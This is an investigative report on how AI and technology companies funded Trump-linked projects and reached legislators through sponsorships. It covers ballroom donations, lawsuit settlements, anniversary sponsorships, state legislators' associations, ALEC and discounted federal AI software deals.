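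Nvidia replied that it gave to a nonpartisan trust. The trust did receive the payment, but the agreement commits it to passing the money on for a White House project, and the White House chose which donors to refer.

By late August 2026, only one of the 37 named donors had disclosed a ballroom gift in its lobbying filings, according to Democrats on the House Natural Resources Committee. They also said donors had not been open about whether they expected anything in return. That silence is weak evidence either way, since companies would probably say nothing whether or not they expected a favour.

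### The lawsuit over construction

The National Trust for Historic Preservation, which is unrelated to the Trust for the National Mall, sued to stop the building work. The case is about whether a president may demolish and rebuild part of the White House without Congress's approval. The government relies on a law that lets the president spend money on, among other things, the "alteration" and "improvement" of the mansion. Judge Leon ordered a halt to above-ground construction in the spring of 2026, but an appeals court let work continue while it considered the case. In August it upheld Leon's decision. Two of its judges wrote that Congress has exclusive authority over the construction and demolition of White House structures.

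The Supreme Court voted five to four on 31 August to let construction continue (CBS News, *Supreme Court continues to allow construction of Trump's White House ballroom*). The majority held that the preservation group probably lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case, and did not decide whether the project was lawful (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Supreme Court Hands Trump a Win in Ballroom Plans*). Chief Justice John Roberts dissented with the three liberal justices, writing that the construction "is likely unlawful" (quoted in Mause, 2026, *Supreme Court Allows Construction on Trump's Ballroom to Continue*).

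The Supreme Court's order in *No. 26A203* allows construction to continue until the Court either declines to hear a full appeal or hears one and issues its judgment. The National Trust for Historic Preservation said in its *Statement on U.S. Supreme Court Decision in National Park Service et al* that it expected the government to file such an appeal. Key parts of the project could be complete within months, according to PBS News' *Supreme Court allows White House to continue construction on Trump's $400 million* (2026), so much of the ballroom may already be standing by the time of any final ruling against it.

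Neither outcome would settle whether a company may give to such a project while it is waiting for a government decision, but the case could affect the gifts indirectly. If presidents need approval from Congress before they build, private money becomes less useful for getting around a Congress that will not pay. After Trump's allies failed to pass a bill with $400 million for the East Wing and a visitor screening centre, most of the Secret Service money went into the repair account.

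### The unexplained $345 million

The Park Service received about $345 million more in September 2026. The administration was vague about a windfall of this kind when *Mystery $300M Windfall Exposed in Trump's Go-To Fund* (Ornedo, 2026) reported on it in November. On 4 December, Raw Story's *Potential MAGA plot uncovered as lawmakers zero in on $345 million mystery* (2026) reported that Senator Jeff Merkley and Representative Chellie Pingree had demanded to know where the $345 million came from. They are the senior Democrats on the subcommittees that handle the Park Service's budget, and they suspect that the money will pay for Trump's building projects.

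It is unknown whether this is the same money as the ballroom gifts on the Post's list. The two totals are close, but a simple match is unlikely. The White House repair account had already been credited with $305 million in private donations by August, which left at most $28 million of the listed gifts still to pass through the Park Service. The September sum is also larger than all 67 listed gifts combined, even before the Trust takes any fee.

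The sums could still overlap, because budget records sometimes include money that an office expects to receive. The $305 million may have been an authorisation for donations that the Park Service had not yet collected. The September deposit of $345 million could then be the ballroom money arriving in bulk, with some other gifts added. If the $305 million had already arrived, most of the September deposit must have come from donors who are not on the Post's list, and private giving through the Park Service would be about twice what the list shows. Nothing published so far connects the deposit to an AI firm.

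## Lawsuit settlements, film deals and sponsored national celebrations

Google's $22 million for the White House ballroom also ended a lawsuit. Companies that license films or sponsor events get something in return too, such as film rights or a logo on a banner. Any amount a company pays beyond what it would have paid someone with no power over it is still a gift. Nobody can observe that amount directly, but rival bids, payments to other plaintiffs and the strength of the legal claim give some idea of it.

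### The suits over Trump's suspended accounts

In July 2021 Trump sued Twitter, Facebook and YouTube, which had suspended his accounts after the attack on the Capitol. He mainly claimed that they had violated his First Amendment right to free speech. That right applies only against the government, so he had to show that the platforms had acted on the government's behalf. The YouTube suit also claimed that Section 230 was unconstitutional. This 1996 law lets platforms remove posts in good faith and generally shields them from liability for what users write (Fortune, 2025). FIRE, a free-speech group, considers both claims meritless.

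Judge James Donato dismissed Trump's suit against Twitter in May 2022 (Melley, 2022, *Judge rejects Trump lawsuit challenging ban from Twitter*). He found that the alleged facts were "not nearly enough" to treat Twitter as an arm of the state, as quoted in law professor Eric Goldman's *Twitter Defeats Trump's Deplatforming Lawsuit*. Trump appealed, and the other two suits went on hold because the three cases were functionally identical, according to Above the Law's *Zuck Throws Cash At Trump To Settle Deplatforming Trollsuit* (2025). After he won the 2024 election, his lawyers filed to reopen the YouTube case, which had been dormant since 2023.

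| Company | Settled | Total | Part for a Trump project | State of the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | January 2025 | $25 million | $22 million, presidential library | On hold |
| X (formerly Twitter) | February 2025 | about $10 million | Balance after legal fees, presidential library | Dismissed, appeal pending |
| YouTube (Google) | September 2025 | $24.5 million | $22 million, White House ballroom | Closed in 2023; Trump then sought to reopen it |

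The three companies paid about $59.5 million in all, at least $44 million of it for the library and the ballroom. X's share is uncertain. Bloomberg Government's *Google to Pay $24.5 Million to End Trump Jan. 6 Ban Lawsuit* notes that court filings do not give the settlement's terms and that the $10 million figure comes from unnamed sources. Value The Markets' *Trump settles suit against Elon Musk's X over his post-Jan. 6 ban* reports that some of the money was expected to cover Trump's legal fees, so the library would get less than $10 million.

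Meta's negotiations began after Mark Zuckerberg visited Trump in November 2024 and Trump suggested resolving the suit, according to the radio station KSFO. Trump signed the agreement in the Oval Office nine days after taking office, according to the Benton Institute's *Meta to Pay $25 Million to Settle 2021 Trump Lawsuit*. Of Meta's payment, $22 million will go to a library that does not exist yet. ABC News had agreed a month earlier to pay $15 million towards the same library to settle a defamation suit. The two settlements will bring the library $37 million, and leftover inaugural money may be added.

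### How much of the settlements was a gift

A company settling a lawsuit on its legal merits should pay no more than its expected loss in court plus the cost of continuing the case. Suppose Meta would have spent $5 million to finish the case and had a 5% chance of losing. Paying $25 million would then have been worthwhile only if Meta expected a defeat to cost it at least $400 million. These numbers are invented, but with a claim this weak, the potential award would have to be very large to justify the payment under any plausible assumptions.

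Several people and groups sued YouTube alongside Trump, including the American Conservative Union and the author Naomi Wolf. These other plaintiffs will share $2.5 million, according to *YouTube to pay $24.5m to settle lawsuit over Trump's account suspension* (Power, 2025). Trump's part of the settlement was nearly nine times as much. He had a far larger audience to lose, which could justify a larger award, but only if he had some chance of winning one.

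ABC's settlement supports the same conclusion. Trump's complaint against ABC at least involved an inaccurate statement that its anchor had made about him on air. Yet Meta and Google each paid about $10 million more than ABC to end suits much like the one Donato had dismissed.

X paid the least of the three companies, which makes sense because it was the only one that had already won in court. *Musk's X Agrees to Pay $10M to Settle Trump Suit, WSJ Reports* (Bajwa, 2025) relays that Trump's team considered letting the suit fizzle out because Elon Musk was close to the president and had spent $250 million to help elect him. That earlier spending may also have reduced the amount X needed to pay.

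*Trump obtains another settlement as YouTube agrees to pay $24.5 million* (Brodkin, 2025) reports that Google's executives wanted to pay less than Meta had, and they paid $500,000 less. Lawyers often use similar settlements as a benchmark, so this alone is not suspicious. But Meta's settlement was also a payment to a sitting president, so it is weak evidence of what the claim against Google was worth.

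The companies had ordinary reasons to settle, but the same reasons applied in 2023, when they were content to wait. YouTube said it wanted to avoid the cost and risk of further litigation, and neither it nor Meta admitted wrongdoing. The sums are trivial for companies of this size, while a long case takes up executives' time and may expose internal messages. Trump's lawyer, John Coale, attributed the change to the election. The Guardian's *YouTube agrees to pay Trump $24.5m to settle lawsuit over account suspension* quotes him as saying that without it, "we would have been in court for 1,000 years". He also told the newspaper that the suits had "changed tech behavior". Goldman used the term "influence-peddling" in Michigan Public's report on the YouTube settlement.

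A plaintiff normally keeps his damages or gives them away later. According to the YouTube settlement filing, Trump "has directed" the $22 million to the Trust for the National Mall "on his behalf". By that wording, the money was Trump's and he was the ballroom's donor, though the White House listed Google as a donor. The distinction affects who can claim credit for the gift more than what Google got for it. One advantage of this route is that the amount appeared in a public court filing, a year before the size of most other ballroom gifts became known.

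Most of what Meta and Google paid therefore looks like a gift, probably made for protection. The evidence indicates that they overpaid, but it doesn't show that they bought a particular decision. Neither settlement coincided with a known approval like the one Paramount needed from the Federal Communications Commission for a business deal when it paid $16 million to end Trump's suit against CBS. FIRE calls Paramount's settlement "a thinly veiled prerequisite" to that approval.

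### Amazon's film about Melania Trump

Amazon's purchase of a documentary about Melania Trump is easier to assess because another company bid for it. She pitched the film to Jeff Bezos before the inauguration, when he and his fiancée met the Trumps. According to Public Citizen, Amazon then agreed to pay $40 million for the licence, more than it had ever spent on a documentary. Disney made the next-highest offer, $14 million.

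| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Amazon's licence fee | $40 million |
| Disney's offer | $14 million |
| Amazon's marketing | $35 million |
| Takings by early March 2026 | $16.6 million |

If Disney's bid is a fair guide to the film's value, Amazon overpaid by about $26 million. A buyer in an auction usually needs to beat the next bid only slightly. Amazon might not have known Disney's offer, and a streaming service can value a film more than a rival does if it expects the film to attract subscribers. But a premium this large is hard to explain by a misjudged auction alone.

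Box office takings are weaker evidence of a gift than they seem. Amazon spent $75 million in all and cinemas took in less than a quarter of that, but Amazon also got a film to stream, and ticket sales don't measure its value to the subscription business. Plenty of films also lose money without anyone having intended a gift. The comparison with Disney is better evidence because both companies were guessing the film's value at the same time.

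The marketing budget was separate from the fee, so Amazon had no need to spend it if it wanted only to enrich the first lady. The company may have been trying to earn back its money, and it may also have wanted the Trumps to see the film launched on a grand scale. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and Tim Cook of Apple attended a private screening at the White House.

Public Citizen cites Wall Street Journal reporting that more than 70% of the fee was to go directly to Melania Trump, not to an institution. Amazon also licensed episodes of Donald Trump's old television show, *The Apprentice*, and he is likely to profit as an executive producer.

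### The 2025 parade and America250

The United States celebrated its 250th anniversary in 2026. Congress had created the U.S. Semiquincentennial Commission ten years earlier to prepare for it, with members from both parties, federal agencies and the private sector. The commission works with a nonprofit, the America250 Foundation, and both go by the name America250.

In June 2025, America250 helped run a military parade in Washington for the Army's 250th birthday, which fell on Trump's birthday. It hired the firm of Trump's fundraiser, Meredith O'Rourke, to raise some of the money, according to *From Vanity to Insanity*, a July 2026 staff report by House Natural Resources Committee Democrats that the committee has not adopted. Amazon sponsored the parade for an undisclosed amount. Oracle and Palantir sponsor America250, but that does not establish that they paid for the parade. CREW found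 that America250's donors could get a "VIP experience" at the event.

Relations between America250 and the White House then broke down. According to the staff report, which relies heavily on unnamed sources, the White House wanted America250's programme to include events such as a prayer gathering and a cage fight, and America250 declined to lead them. O'Rourke's firm stopped raising money for America250 in September 2025.

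### Freedom 250

The administration's own organization for the anniversary, Freedom 250, registered as a company the following month. It belongs to the National Park Foundation, a charity that Congress set up in 1967 to support the national parks. Jeff Reinbold told Congress that the foundation, which he runs, had created Freedom 250 at the Park Service's request.

| | America250 | Freedom 250 |
|---|---|---|
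| Created by | Congress, in 2016 | The National Park Foundation, in 2025 |
| Who runs it | A commission with members from both parties | A committee of the foundation's leaders and Trump's adviser Chris LaCivita; Trump chose the chief executive |
| Reports to Congress | Every quarter | Outside the commission's reporting rules |
| List of supporters | Separates those who pay from those who help in other ways | Lists "sponsors" and "partners" without a clear distinction |
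| Anonymous donors | Allowed | Allowed |

Congress requires quarterly reports on America250's work, as Senator Schiff's office (2026) pointed out in a letter about Freedom 250. Freedom 250's finances will appear only in the foundation's annual tax return, possibly after the company has dissolved. The two organizations differ less on donor anonymity than critics imply. *Trump-backed organizer of America's 250th birthday events may have duped donors*, from Representative Huffman's office, acknowledges that America250 can also keep its donors' names secret.

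Freedom 250 offered sponsors benefits at set prices, much as the inaugural committee had. The New York Times obtained its fundraising materials, which Fountain (2026), in *Trump's Freedom 250 draws corporate sponsors with business before his administration*, summarises:

| Contribution | Main benefits |
|---|---|
| $500,000 | VIP access, invitations and preferred seating |
| $1 million | Invitation to a private reception hosted by Trump, with a photo |
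| $2.5 million | A speaking role at a Fourth of July event in Washington |
| $10 million | All of these at every event, logo rights and a tailored press release |

Tiers like these are common in event sponsorship, but it is unusual for the benefits to include access to the president. Unlike a logo, which promotes a company to its customers, a private reception with Trump is mainly useful to a company that wants something from him.

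Fourteen companies, including Oracle and Palantir, backed both organisations by July 2026. In August, *Huffman, Dexter Demand Records from Corporate Sponsors of Freedom 250* (House Natural Resources Committee Democrats, 2026) announced letters to 23 sponsors and partners. The recipients included Oracle and Palantir, as well as SoftBank, the Japanese investor in AI data centres, and January AI, a health-technology company. Nvidia, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, which all gave to the ballroom, were not among the recipients. Oracle had not given to the inauguration either, so its support for the anniversary is its clearest institutional gift.

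It is not clear which of the named sponsors paid cash. The foundation confirmed eleven cash donors that had not asked for anonymity, including January AI but not Oracle or Palantir, which Freedom 250's website lists as sponsors. Those two may have given services, paid later or asked for their payments to stay private. The Campaign Legal Center has filed a complaint alleging that Oracle, Palantir and five other companies failed to report Freedom 250 donations in their lobbying disclosures. If they gave no money, they may have had nothing to report.

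Some companies seem to have sponsored both celebrations as a hedge. Bruce Freed, who advises companies on political spending, told Fountain that sponsors wanted America250's safe patriotic branding but did not want to be missing from the president's preferred celebration. Most sponsors, though, backed only one. In June 2026, America250 had 62 sponsors and Freedom 250 had 20, with 12 in common, according to Public Citizen's *MAGA 250! $103M in Federal Contracts Flow to Trumpified "Freedom 250" Events*. Fifty companies had therefore sponsored the anniversary without publicly backing Trump's version of it, which is some evidence that they had ordinary civic or commercial motives.

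Companies sponsored national anniversaries long before Trump's presidency. Five, including General Motors and Pepsi-Cola, funded a travelling exhibition for the 1976 bicentennial, which critics nicknamed the "buy-centennial". Fountain found no evidence linking Freedom 250 sponsorships to the sponsors' dealings with the administration.

### Who vetted the sponsors

The National Park Foundation's usual checks are stricter than those for the ballroom. It sends corporate donations over $100,000 to the Interior Department for review, according to the Democratic staff report. Every package on Freedom 250's price list would exceed that threshold. But the foundation could not confirm that it had the power to block a Freedom 250 donation that failed its standards, and it said it did not help design the packages. The review also concerns the integrity of the Interior Department and the Park Service,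 so, like the ballroom check, it may miss a sponsor's business with other departments.

The people who might enforce such checks were also raising the money. O'Rourke and LaCivita both sit on the foundation's board, and O'Rourke's firm circulated the sponsorship packages. A company approached about the parade, the ballroom and Freedom 250 might therefore have dealt with the same fundraiser each time, although three different nonprofits received the money.

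The staff report's most serious allegation is that fundraisers gave Freedom 250's bank details to donors who meant to support America250. If this is true, some sponsors of the president's celebration did not choose to fund it. Biesecker and Boak (2026) reported in *Democrats accuse Trump-linked fundraisers of fraud over diverted donations for America's anniversary* that Danielle Alvarez, a Freedom 250 spokesperson, called the staff report "categorically false". The allegation rests on unnamed sources, and the staff report does not identify any donor whose money was diverted.

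Whether Freedom 250 accepts foreign money is also disputed. Its chief executive, Keith Krach, told an audience at the World Economic Forum in Davos that the organization had "tool kits for countries, states, companies", according to The Irish Times' *Trump allies offer access to president for $1m* (2026). Alvarez said that Freedom 250 was not accepting foreign donations. SAP, a German software company, is a confirmed cash donor, but her statement could still be accurate if SAP's American subsidiary paid.

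The foundation said that most of Freedom 250's operating funds came from Congress, and Fountain puts federal anniversary grants to the foundation at nearly $80 million. In July 2026 the administration asked Congress for more money. Senator Merkley's office objected in *Ranking Member Merkley Presses Secretary Burgum on Misusing National Park Service Funding* that private donors were supposed to cover costs beyond the first $150 million. Public Citizen has sued to obtain the agreement between the Park Service and the foundation, as it did for the ballroom contract.

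### Easter eggs, Davos and the AI Action Plan

AI firms have also paid for smaller events. Amazon, Meta and Google's YouTube sponsored the White House Easter Egg Roll in 2025, and Meta and Google did so again in 2026, all for undisclosed sums. The event is a children's party on the White House lawn, and displaying a logo there has some ordinary advertising value. Microsoft spent up to $1 million on "USA House", the venue for Trump's visit to Davos in January 2026. Corporate sponsorship is common at Davos, but this payment stands out because Trump leads a government that buys Microsoft's software.

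The White House launched its AI Action Plan in July 2025 at a summit sponsored, according to Public Citizen, by the *All-In* podcast. One of the podcast's hosts, David Sacks, was then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, so a business associated with a government adviser was sponsoring the launch of a policy in his own field. The plan called for less "red tape" and discouraged the early closure of power plants, both of which suit companies building data centres. The sponsorship is unlikely to have influenced the plan, since Sacks already had influence with the president, but it let the podcast share a stage with the president.

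## Sponsorship of legislators' associations, party conferences and parliamentary groups

The United States has more than 7,000 state legislators, who write many of the AI laws that the White House wants to override. They are hard for a company to court one by one, but it can reach many at once by paying the associations that bring them together. Amazon gave $5 million to the White House ballroom, a project that let companies please one president, while the top sponsorship tier at the legislators' main association starts at $50,000 a year.

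### What sponsors of the National Conference of State Legislatures get

The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) is a bipartisan association that provides research, training and meetings for all state legislatures. Its money comes mainly from state dues and the NCSL Foundation for State Legislatures, a charity that sells sponsorships in four tiers.

The prices and sponsor counts below come from NCSL's *2025 Annual Report*. The January 2025 sponsor names come from the full list in the NCSL Foundation's *Board of Directors Winter Meeting* (2025). The May 2026 names come from Wimbish (2026), a journalist at the left-leaning magazine *The American Prospect*, who named only some sponsors in each tier.

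| Tier | Yearly price | Sponsors in 2025 | AI firms, January 2025 | AI firms named in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitol Circle | $50,000 or more | 43 | Amazon, Google | Amazon, Google, Oracle |
| Platinum | $30,000 | 68 | Meta, Oracle | Meta |
| Gold | $15,000 | 109 | Microsoft, OpenAI | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Silver | $10,000 | 87 | Credo AI (AI governance) | None |

Anthropic joined after January 2025, and Oracle moved up a tier. Microsoft may still be a sponsor, since the list of 2026 sponsors is incomplete. Nvidia and Palantir, both large donors to the ballroom, were not on the 2025 list. They may have less to fear from state AI laws because they sell chips and software rather than consumer chatbots.

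For the 2025 fiscal year the Foundation aimed to raise $5 million in unrestricted money. It budgeted $3.4 million for NCSL and $1.6 million for its own running costs. It is unclear how much NCSL depends on sponsors, because a spokesperson did not tell Wimbish how much the states pay in dues.

The main event, the annual Legislative Summit, drew 1,599 legislators and more than 950 sponsor representatives to Boston in 2025, or about three representatives for every five legislators. With that many people there, a sponsor's representative can't be sure of a useful conversation with any particular legislator.

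Higher tiers give access to smaller meetings. In 2025 the Foundation limited sponsors' places at two symposiums for legislative leaders, at Lake Tahoe and in Iceland, to the Capitol Circle and Platinum tiers. More than 75 leaders attended the Iceland symposium. Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle qualified, but OpenAI and Microsoft did not. Gold sponsors could attend a November meeting in Philadelphia with 50 legislators from 29 states, chosen by their leaders as rising figures. Moving from Gold to Platinum would have cost OpenAI another $15,000 a year, which it could easily afford, so it apparently did not value the extra access much.

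A leaflet from the NCSL Foundation (2022) gives more detail on the top tier. For $50,000 a sponsor could suggest topics to the officers of NCSL's standing committees, offer position papers for NCSL's website and attend regular events with NCSL's officers. It could also direct $20,000 of the fee to a programme of its choice, with options including sponsoring a task force for $10,000 or taking a single place, for the full $20,000, on a learning programme with legislative leaders. In 2025 NCSL's programmes of this kind took 12 presiding officers to Normandy and 11 leaders to Greece, though NCSL does not mention any sponsors on either trip. The sponsorship terms may have changed since 2022.

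Some sponsors also help run the Foundation. In January 2025 its board had 55 members: 17 legislators, 10 legislative staff and 28 people from companies, trade groups, unions and other outside organisations. Google, Apple and Waymo (a self-driving car company owned by Google's parent) each had an employee on the board. The board oversees the Foundation's fundraising and its grants to NCSL, but does not adopt NCSL's policies. Board membership gives these employees a regular reason to meet senior legislators as colleagues.

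### One sponsor's session, from fee to legislation

OpenAI's sponsorship in early 2025 can be traced further than most. In January, the Foundation listed OpenAI at the $15,000 tier. On 7 and 8 February, NCSL's task force on AI, cybersecurity and privacy met at a hotel in Tampa, Florida. In the agenda, NCSL (2025) credited the Foundation's "generous support" with making the meeting possible.

At 11 a.m. on the second day, Mohammed Husain, an OpenAI engineer, had half an hour for a talk called "AI in Action". Bob Duff, the majority leader of the Connecticut Senate and a member of the Foundation's board, moderated. Immediately afterwards, Jacqui Irwin, a member of the California Assembly, and Thomas Alexander, president of the South Carolina Senate, presided over the task force's business meeting, which included an item on its work for the rest of the year. James Maroney, a Connecticut senator,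 and Giovanni Capriglione, a Texas representative, had moderated sessions earlier that morning.

OpenAI therefore had the attention of some of the state legislators most involved in AI policy. But the agenda does not list who attended, so Maroney and Capriglione may not have heard the talk. The agenda also does not show that OpenAI got the slot because it paid the fee. NCSL might have invited OpenAI anyway, since legislators studying AI had good reason to hear from the maker of ChatGPT.

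The other speakers give some indication that sponsorship mattered. The only companies with speakers at the meeting were OpenAI, the software company Adobe and DeleteMe, which removes people's personal data from the web. All three were Foundation sponsors, each in a different tier. The remaining speakers came from public bodies, a university and an association of state technology officials. With only three companies this could be chance, but an earlier meeting looks similar. The agenda for NCSL's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2023) lists 24 sponsors of the task force itself. Microsoft, Google and the software trade group BSA were among them, and each had its own session. Microsoft's was to include "considerations for policymakers when considering legislation". The meeting took place in a venue belonging to AT&T, another sponsor.

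Two bills came soon after the Tampa meeting. Capriglione had filed a broad Texas AI bill in December 2024, and in March 2025 he filed a narrower one, which became law in June. In May the Connecticut Senate passed Maroney's bill to regulate AI, but the House did not vote on it that year. No public record connects OpenAI's talk to either bill. Businesses had openly criticised the first Texas bill, and that criticism is a simpler explanation for the narrower version than a half-hour talk. Husain's job title, solutions engineer, also suggests that the talk was more likely a product demonstration than an argument about legislation.

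It is plausible but unproven that the fee led to the session, and there is no evidence that the session led to a bill. Testing whether it did would require knowing who attended and how their later votes compared with those of similar legislators who stayed away.

The sequence is more suggestive in an industry unrelated to AI. The American Kratom Association, which represents sellers of a plant-based stimulant, was a top-tier sponsor, and its lobbyist, Mac Haddow, sat on the Foundation's board. Wimbish reports that at a 2025 conference the Foundation's president, Brian Patrick Kennedy, introduced Haddow as a "good friend" and gave him the platform to call for kratom legislation. Kennedy was a senior legislator in Rhode Island, one of six states that then banned kratom sales. In April 2026 Rhode Island became the first of the six to lift its ban. The friendship may have mattered more than the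 sponsorship fee, and sponsorship alone did not end the bans in the other five states.

### Who sets NCSL's agenda and policy

Critics accuse NCSL of letting sponsors decide what legislators learn about. Joe Bolkcom, a Democrat who spent 24 years in the Iowa legislature, told Wimbish that corporations invest in NCSL when they have "hot issues" in the states. Two unnamed former attendees said companies pay to help plan the sessions. One of them said NCSL once opened its tax policy task force meetings to anyone for a nominal charge, then introduced a minimum fee of $5,000 a year and later raised it to $15,000. The $5,000 fee included a private dinner and a call to discuss future topics and speakers.

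The case of the Council on State Taxation, which lobbies on tax for large companies, is better evidence for the critics because it is documented in written agendas. The council pays only $10,000 a year, the cheapest tier, yet its officials appeared on numerous NCSL panels over 12 years, sometimes two at a time. If that fee is enough to secure those appearances, its size may matter less than attending year after year. But the council also has expertise in state tax law, so a neutral organiser might have invited it just as often.

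NCSL did not answer Wimbish's questions about these criticisms. Its written rules leave formal policymaking to legislators. Under the rules NCSL (2026) put forward for amendment in July, "any legislator may file" a policy directive or resolution. Its committees discuss proposed policies before the summit. A sponsor that wants NCSL to adopt a position therefore needs a legislator to propose it. These rules do not cover the choice of speakers and topics, which is the critics' main objection.

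The AI positions of the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) are good evidence that sponsors do not control its policy. Google, Meta and OpenAI lobbied the White House to override state AI laws. NCSL strongly opposed a ten-year federal moratorium on such laws in 2025, and later gave awards to ten senators who had helped remove it from a budget bill. In the policy text prepared for its July meeting, NCSL (2026) also calls for transparency and for AI developers to bear some responsibility for the effects of their systems.

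Sponsors were least likely to prevail on the moratorium, because NCSL exists partly to defend the powers of state legislatures and would have had to oppose its own members to support it. Sponsors have a better chance with legislators who have not yet decided what a state AI law should require. Panels and private dinners may influence these legislators even if NCSL's official positions do not change.

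NCSL tells prospective sponsors of the Foundation that they can "promote your positions" and have "the most effective impact on the state legislative process". Companies' opponents can sponsor the Foundation too, and its sponsors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Environmental Defense Fund and unions such as the Service Employees International Union. But a $10,000 fee is much easier for Google to pay than for a small consumer group, and one former attendee told Wimbish that they had struggled to get their own organisation to pay.

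The National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL) charges companies for a partnership programme that it says is "modeled after" those of NCSL and three similar groups (NCOIL, 2026). The programme's stated purpose is to give NCOIL income that does not depend on specific conference sessions. Separating income from sessions would answer some of the criticism of NCSL, provided that partners cannot influence the sessions in other ways.

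### The National Governors Association

Governors sign or veto state laws and run agencies that buy software. The National Governors Association (NGA) offers companies partnerships in three main tiers. Its current list has Amazon and Microsoft at Platinum, OpenAI at Gold, and Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia at Silver. Google, which pays for the top tier at the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), is not on the NGA list.

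Amazon and Microsoft sell cloud services to state governments, so their place in the top tier fits a commercial motive at least as well as a regulatory one. NGA invites partners to "showcase your public sector clients", which is useful mainly to companies that already have such clients. It also offers partners more visibility with governors and their senior staff, and says executives can raise their own profiles.

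NGA does not publish its prices. As a rough comparison, *Partners Program Membership Benefits*, from the smaller Midwestern Governors Association, lists the Gold level at $20,000 a year, including four invitations to a reception or luncheon hosted by a governor. NGA's higher tiers probably cost more, since it represents governors from the whole country.

NGA presents the programme as bipartisan and practical, under headings such as "policy not politics". Its partners include companies, the American Civil Liberties Union and a gun-control group. As with NCSL, this breadth makes it hard to see a partnership as a favour to any particular governor. It looks like an ordinary payment for access that many organisations are willing to make.

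### ALEC, where companies vote on model bills

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) goes further than either association by giving companies a vote. The nonprofit promotes limited government and free markets, and drafts model policies for legislators to introduce in their states. Legislators pay $200 for two years' membership. A 2024 version of ALEC's *Private Sector Membership* page listed three levels for companies, at $7,000, $12,000 and $25,000 a year, and a seat on a task force for another $5,000. On the current page, ALEC gives no prices but still promises companies "a seat at the table".

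The task force seat came with priority for speaking at events and one voting representative, who could "debate, discuss and vote on model policy". At those prices, a company could have a vote for $12,000, less than OpenAI paid NCSL for a tier without one.

According to InfluenceWatch, an ALEC model policy needs a legislator to sponsor it. Legislators and private members on the task force then vote separately, and both groups must approve the policy before ALEC's board can adopt it. Companies therefore cannot pass a model policy without legislators' agreement, but their role is more than advisory because together they can block one that most legislators on the task force want.

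A model policy has no legal force until a legislature passes it. The example closest to the technology industry in ALEC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) is a Tennessee law on teaching students to use social media safely. ALEC says the law builds on an ALEC model policy that Florida and Virginia had already used. The report does not link any company to that model.

AI has become a major subject at ALEC. In ALEC's *Record Breaking Attendance in Orlando*, its chief executive called data centres and AI "without question, the biggest topic" at the 2026 annual meeting. The meeting approved 74 model policies, up from 44 a year earlier, according to ALEC (2026). *AI Takes Center Stage at State Legislative Gatherings*, by MultiState, a government-relations firm that sponsors NCSL, describes a draft model act that would stop states and local governments from imposing taxes that single out AI. Such an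 act would benefit every AI developer, whether or not it had paid ALEC.

There is little direct evidence that AI firms pay ALEC. The Center for Media and Democracy, a watchdog that has long criticised ALEC, obtained the sponsor list for ALEC's July 2024 annual meeting. No AI developer was on that list or on the one for ALEC's December summit. The top tier of sponsors in July included NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies. At ALEC's 2026 annual meeting, NetChoice's president appeared on a panel about data centres and AI with Texas state senator Paul Bettencourt, according to NetChoice (2026). AI firms could be paying through trade groups like NetChoice, or could be ALEC members without sponsoring its meetings.

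ALEC's task forces are also harder to observe than NCSL's. A legislator's disclosure filing with the New Hampshire Secretary of State (2023) includes an ALEC agenda that marks the technology task force's session "Members Only". ALEC publishes more than 1,000 finished model policies online, but outsiders cannot see who argued for them or how the companies voted.

### Politicians' charities, party events and parliamentary groups

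A company can also please officeholders by supporting a charity or event connected to them. Some members of Congress belong to caucuses with affiliated charities, such as the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation, which funds scholarships and holds an annual policy conference. In California, politicians often ask companies to support a charity or public programme. The state calls such gifts behested payments and sets no limit on them. Economists have studied donations to politicians' favoured charities as a possible form of lobbying.

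In Britain, companies rent stands and sponsor receptions at the annual party conferences. They also support all-party parliamentary groups, in which MPs and peers with a shared interest meet informally. An outside organisation often does the groups' administrative work. In the European Union, companies sponsor policy events in Brussels and have supplied cars and drinks to governments holding the six-month rotating Council presidency.

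The disclosure rules differ widely:

| Channel | What must be disclosed |
|---|---|
| Legislators' and governors' associations | Federal tax law does not require charities to publish their donors' names |
| Charities linked to members of Congress | Companies with lobbyists report gifts to bodies that a member set up, finances or controls, and payments for events honouring a member |
| Payments at a California politician's request | The politician reports them within 30 days once one source has given $5,000 in a year |
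| US party conventions | The host committee, a local nonprofit that raises money for the event, names its donors to the FEC after the convention |
| British party conferences | Parties report large sponsorships as donations, but ordinary stand hire does not count |
| All-party parliamentary groups | Groups register benefits worth more than £1,500 from one source in a year |
| EU Council presidencies | The Council has only non-binding guidance on sponsorship |
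| Policy events in Brussels | Companies on the EU's lobbying register give their total lobbying costs in broad bands |

California's rule is the most useful for studying influence because each report names the company, the amount and the politician who asked for the gift. When a member of Congress makes a similar request, the company may have to report the gift, but no one has to report the request.

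British disclosure rules do not cover all sponsorship at party conferences. Think tanks and media companies run many of the fringe events, and a company that sponsors one pays the organiser, not the party. The payment then need not appear in the party's donation reports, even if a minister is the main speaker. A company that gives the same sum to a parliamentary group on AI would appear in Parliament's public register.

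## Free software, deep discounts and donated staff

AI firms can also give governments their products. In August 2025 OpenAI began offering ChatGPT to every US federal agency for $1 a year, whatever the number of users. The offer resembled Airbnb's gift of free lodging to the inaugural committee, but that gift was only useful until the inauguration ended. An agency that has used a product for a year often wants to keep it and then has to pay.

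An offer like this is partly an in-kind gift and partly a sales promotion. The agency gets the software free or at a discount for a limited time, but it may later overpay because leaving has become difficult. When the agency accepts the offer, nobody knows how much it will overpay.

### The one-dollar deals

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates purchases for the rest of the federal government. Its OneGov programme, launched in 2025, seeks a single price for all agencies. GSA (2025) announced an agreement with OpenAI on 6 August, and similar agreements with other AI firms followed. The table combines those announcements with the terms on GSA's *OneGov IT* page and the 2026 renewals.

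| Supplier | Original offer | Who could use it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency for a year | Federal agencies | Half off usage charges, October 2026 to December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 | Civilian agencies, Congress and the courts | 40% off usage charges, announced October 2026 |
| Google | $0.47 per agency for a year | Federal agencies | Same price extended twice, to 28 February 2027 |
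| xAI | $0.42 per department, agency or bureau | Federal agencies | Original offer runs to March 2027 |
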